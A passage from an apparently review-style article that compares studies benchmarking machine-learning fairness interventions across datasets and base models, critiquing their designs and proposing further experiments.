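To compare collections of datasets, Simson and colleagues checked whether each method came first on at least one dataset, separately for the gap in true positive rates and the gap in selection rates. The five datasets in the middle column are a collection they chose by the same procedure from data with open licences.

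| Intervention | Adult, COMPAS and German Credit | Five open datasets | All 44 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned Fair Representations | Both gaps | Both gaps | Both gaps |
| Grid search | Both gaps | Both gaps | Both gaps |
| Adversarial debiasing | Both gaps | Both gaps | Both gaps |
| Meta-Algorithm | Both gaps | Selection rates | Both gaps |
| Disparate Impact Remover | Never first | Both gaps | True positive rates |
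| GerryFair | Never first | Both gaps | Both gaps |
| Post-processing | Never first | Both gaps | Both gaps |

The three methods that tend to rank well across the whole corpus each come first at least once on the usual three datasets, so those datasets are partly informative. But a researcher who tested only on them would conclude that Disparate Impact Remover, GerryFair and the post-processing method are never the best choice, although each comes first on other data.

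This comparison favours the new collections. Simson and colleagues chose the five open datasets because these same methods gave conflicting results on them, so we should expect a wider range of winners. A fairer check would choose the datasets using some methods and then count the winners among the other methods. The table also contains an error. It shows Disparate Impact Remover winning on selection rates among the five open datasets but never among the 44 that include them, which is impossible.

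### One threshold tool in eight evaluations

FairGround applies several methods to many datasets, while *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, from September 2026, tests a single method on different kinds of decision. Its only author, the independent researcher Nithin Narla, applied Fairlearn's threshold tool to logistic regression, random forests and gradient-boosted trees, all with default settings. The table gives the demographic parity difference before and after the adjustment.

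| Evaluation | Groups compared by | Logistic regression | Random forest | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Race | 0.545 → 0.714 | 0.568 → 0.714 | 0.857 → 0.571 |
| COMPAS, groups of 30 or more | Race | 0.385 → 0.187 | 0.202 → 0.163 | 0.361 → 0.200 |
| Folktables income | Race | 0.301 → 0.348 | 0.290 → 0.193 | 0.302 → 0.373 |
| Folktables income, groups of 30 or more | Race | 0.301 → 0.114 | 0.276 → 0.177 | 0.302 → 0.078 |
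| Law School | Race | 0.329 → 0.011 | not tested | 0.351 → 0.030 |
| Law School, prepared differently | Race | 0.329 → 0.010 | 0.336 → 0.012 | 0.342 → 0.014 |
| Student Performance, maths | Sex | 0.212 → 0.010 | 0.235 → 0.363 | 0.237 → 0.215 |
| MEPS | Race | 0.069 → 0.013 | 0.089 → 0.253 | 0.092 → 0.013 |
| Consumer loans | Income band | 0.018 → 0.019 | not tested | 0.024 → 0.018 |
| Farm loans | Business type | 0.005 → 0.016 | not tested | 0.009 → 0.031 |

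The tool reduced the gap in nine of the 14 cases that started above 0.2. Each of the five exceptions reversed when either groups with fewer than 30 test records were left out or the thresholds were fitted on separate data.

The checks make it plausible that the exceptions came from measurement, but Narla applied each one only where it was likely to matter. Narla set a minimum group size for COMPAS and folktables and used separate data for Student Performance and MEPS. Applying both checks to all 21 pairs of model and evaluation would show whether they also reverse any of the successes.

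The 14 cases are also not independent. Narla's Law School evaluation and an evaluation meant to represent FairGround use the same 18,692 records, and together they account for five of the nine successes. Keeping only one of these evaluations leaves six successes in 11 cases or seven in 12, depending on which is kept.

The evidence of harm is weaker, because only four gaps started below 0.05. One of the three increases was only 0.001, and the other two come from the farm loans, where the groups are types of business. An absolute gap of 0.005 can also fall only slightly, so small random changes will usually increase it. Checking the initial gap before adjusting thresholds is sensible advice, but most of the support for it comes from one dataset.

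The study is also limited to seven independent sources, one intervention, untuned models and a single seed, and the maths data has only 395 pupils. Narla partly offsets the lack of co-authors by publishing the code and re-running every script in a fresh software environment, which reproduced all the reported values.

At first, these results changed between identical runs, even though Narla had fixed the seeds of all three base models. This happened because Fairlearn 0.13.0's threshold tool decides some cases by a weighted coin toss, and the code had not set the separate seed for these tosses. Setting it in all 22 places made the results identical. The tosses matter most in tiny groups. The COMPAS test set has only one Native American defendant, so a single toss can move that group's selection rate from 0 to 1.

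### Datasets generated from causal models

Real datasets are scarce, so Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, generated artificial ones. They wanted to know whether advice about fairness survives small changes in how the data arise. Their method has four steps:

1. An algorithm infers a causal graph, a diagram of which columns influence which. Data alone often cannot settle the direction. In Adult, for example, the records fit equally well whether gender influences occupation or occupation influences gender.
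2. For each possible graph, a statistical program estimates how strongly each column depends on its causes, and produces 1,000 versions with slightly different strengths.
3. Each version generates artificial records, and a filter rejects records that are too far from the real ones.
4. A search looks for two of these similar datasets on which the same fairness practice has contradictory effects.

A practice counts as robust if the search times out without finding two datasets on which it has opposite effects on fairness. Removing the gender column from the Adult data failed this test because it reduced the gap in true positive rates by 0.13 on one artificial dataset and increased it by 0.09 on another.

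Monjezi and colleagues then tested two post-processing methods on five datasets with three base models, for 15 cases in all. Fairlearn's threshold tool was robust in five cases and Calibrated Equalized Odds in two. The base model made a large difference. On Adult, the threshold tool changed the gap by between −0.10 and +0.27 with logistic regression, but by no more than 0.01 in either direction with a decision tree. On the student data, the tool was robust with all three models.

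The search looks for the worst pair it can find, so a failure shows that a troublesome dataset could exist, not that one is common. These results therefore do not mean that threshold adjustment fails on two-thirds of datasets. The artificial data may also be less realistic than passing the filter suggests. Only about 17% of the generated heart disease records passed, which suggests that the fitted models described that dataset poorly.

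The source of the contradictions is also uncertain. Causal graphs that cannot be told apart using data should, in principle, be able to generate the same data. The differences between the artificial datasets must therefore come largely from the simple formulas that Monjezi and colleagues fitted and from the random variation in strengths, not from the direction of cause and effect. Their printed formula for the true positive rate also divides by everyone in a group instead of only the people who are actually positive. If the code does the same, part of each measured gap reflects a difference in base rates.

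The study is more convincing as a stress test. An organisation could use it to find out how little its data would have to change before an intervention stopped working.

### Studies that vary both data and base models

A method's results may depend on the dataset, the base model or a particular combination of the two. Finding out which requires testing many base models on many datasets, and none of the main comparisons does so fully.

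| Study | Data | Base models | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simson and colleagues | 44 datasets from 22 sources | Logistic regression, except for in-processing | 7 |
| Feffer and colleagues | 13 datasets from 10 sources | Decision trees and four ways of combining models | 8 |
| Chen and colleagues | 8 scenarios from 5 datasets | Several | 17 |
| Cruz and Hardt | 5 census tasks and MEPS | 4 | 5 |
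| *Where to Intervene?* | 4 datasets | 3 | 8 |
| *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* | 8 evaluations from 7 sources | 3 | 1 |
| Monjezi and colleagues | 5 datasets and artificial variants | 3 | 2 |

Feffer and colleagues combined the interventions with bagging, boosting, voting and stacking, which merge several models into one. Combining models generally made the disparate impact ratio vary less across data splits, but made it slightly worse on average. However, they first used mainly decision trees to choose the best intervention of each type for each dataset, and included only those in the larger test. They would therefore have excluded an intervention that works badly with a single tree but well with boosted trees.

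Their results also show how badly a recommendation can transfer. For small datasets with a fairly high initial disparate impact ratio, the chart's recommendation for a good F1 score is a vote among ten in-processing models. This vote had an F1 score of 0.84 on German Credit but zero on COMPAS, where it correctly identified no positive cases.

*Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* covers 132 tasks, but examines an intervention on several base models in detail only for Alabama incomes. In its results, the ranking of FairPFN and FairTFM (λ = 10) by parity difference depends on the data. FairPFN had the smaller average difference on the 120 census tasks. On 12 tasks from six other datasets, FairTFM was fairer on all three metrics, including parity difference, with almost the same accuracy.

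### What would settle the question

FairGround's data and code are public, so much of the missing evidence could be produced with more computing time. Adding random forests and boosted trees to the baseline and the three pre-processing and post-processing methods would take 4 × 2 × 136 × 5 = 5,440 more runs, the same number as the original experiment. The first and largest batch of the original took 11 hours on 76 processor cores. Tuning the new models would take additional time.

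The analysis would also have to separate noise from real differences between datasets. A simple test is to rank the methods twice on the same dataset, using different splits. If the two rankings disagree as much as rankings from different datasets do, chance explains why the rankings change across datasets. Five seeds are probably too few for this test on the smaller datasets. The comparison should also bring all the methods to the same relaxation level, as Cruz and Hardt did.

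Researchers could then test whether the usual datasets are an adequate guide for choosing a method. They would pick the best method for each base model using only Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, and measure how much less accurate it is than the best method on each of the other 19 sources, at the same level of fairness. The usual datasets would be adequate if the loss were a fraction of a percentage point, even if the exact rankings changed, but not if it were several points.

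In the second case, dataset properties would matter much more. Researchers would need to state in advance which method should perform best at a given AUC or difference in base rates, then test the prediction on data sources not used to form it. If such predictions held up, a lender could measure those properties on its own records and choose a method before training anything.
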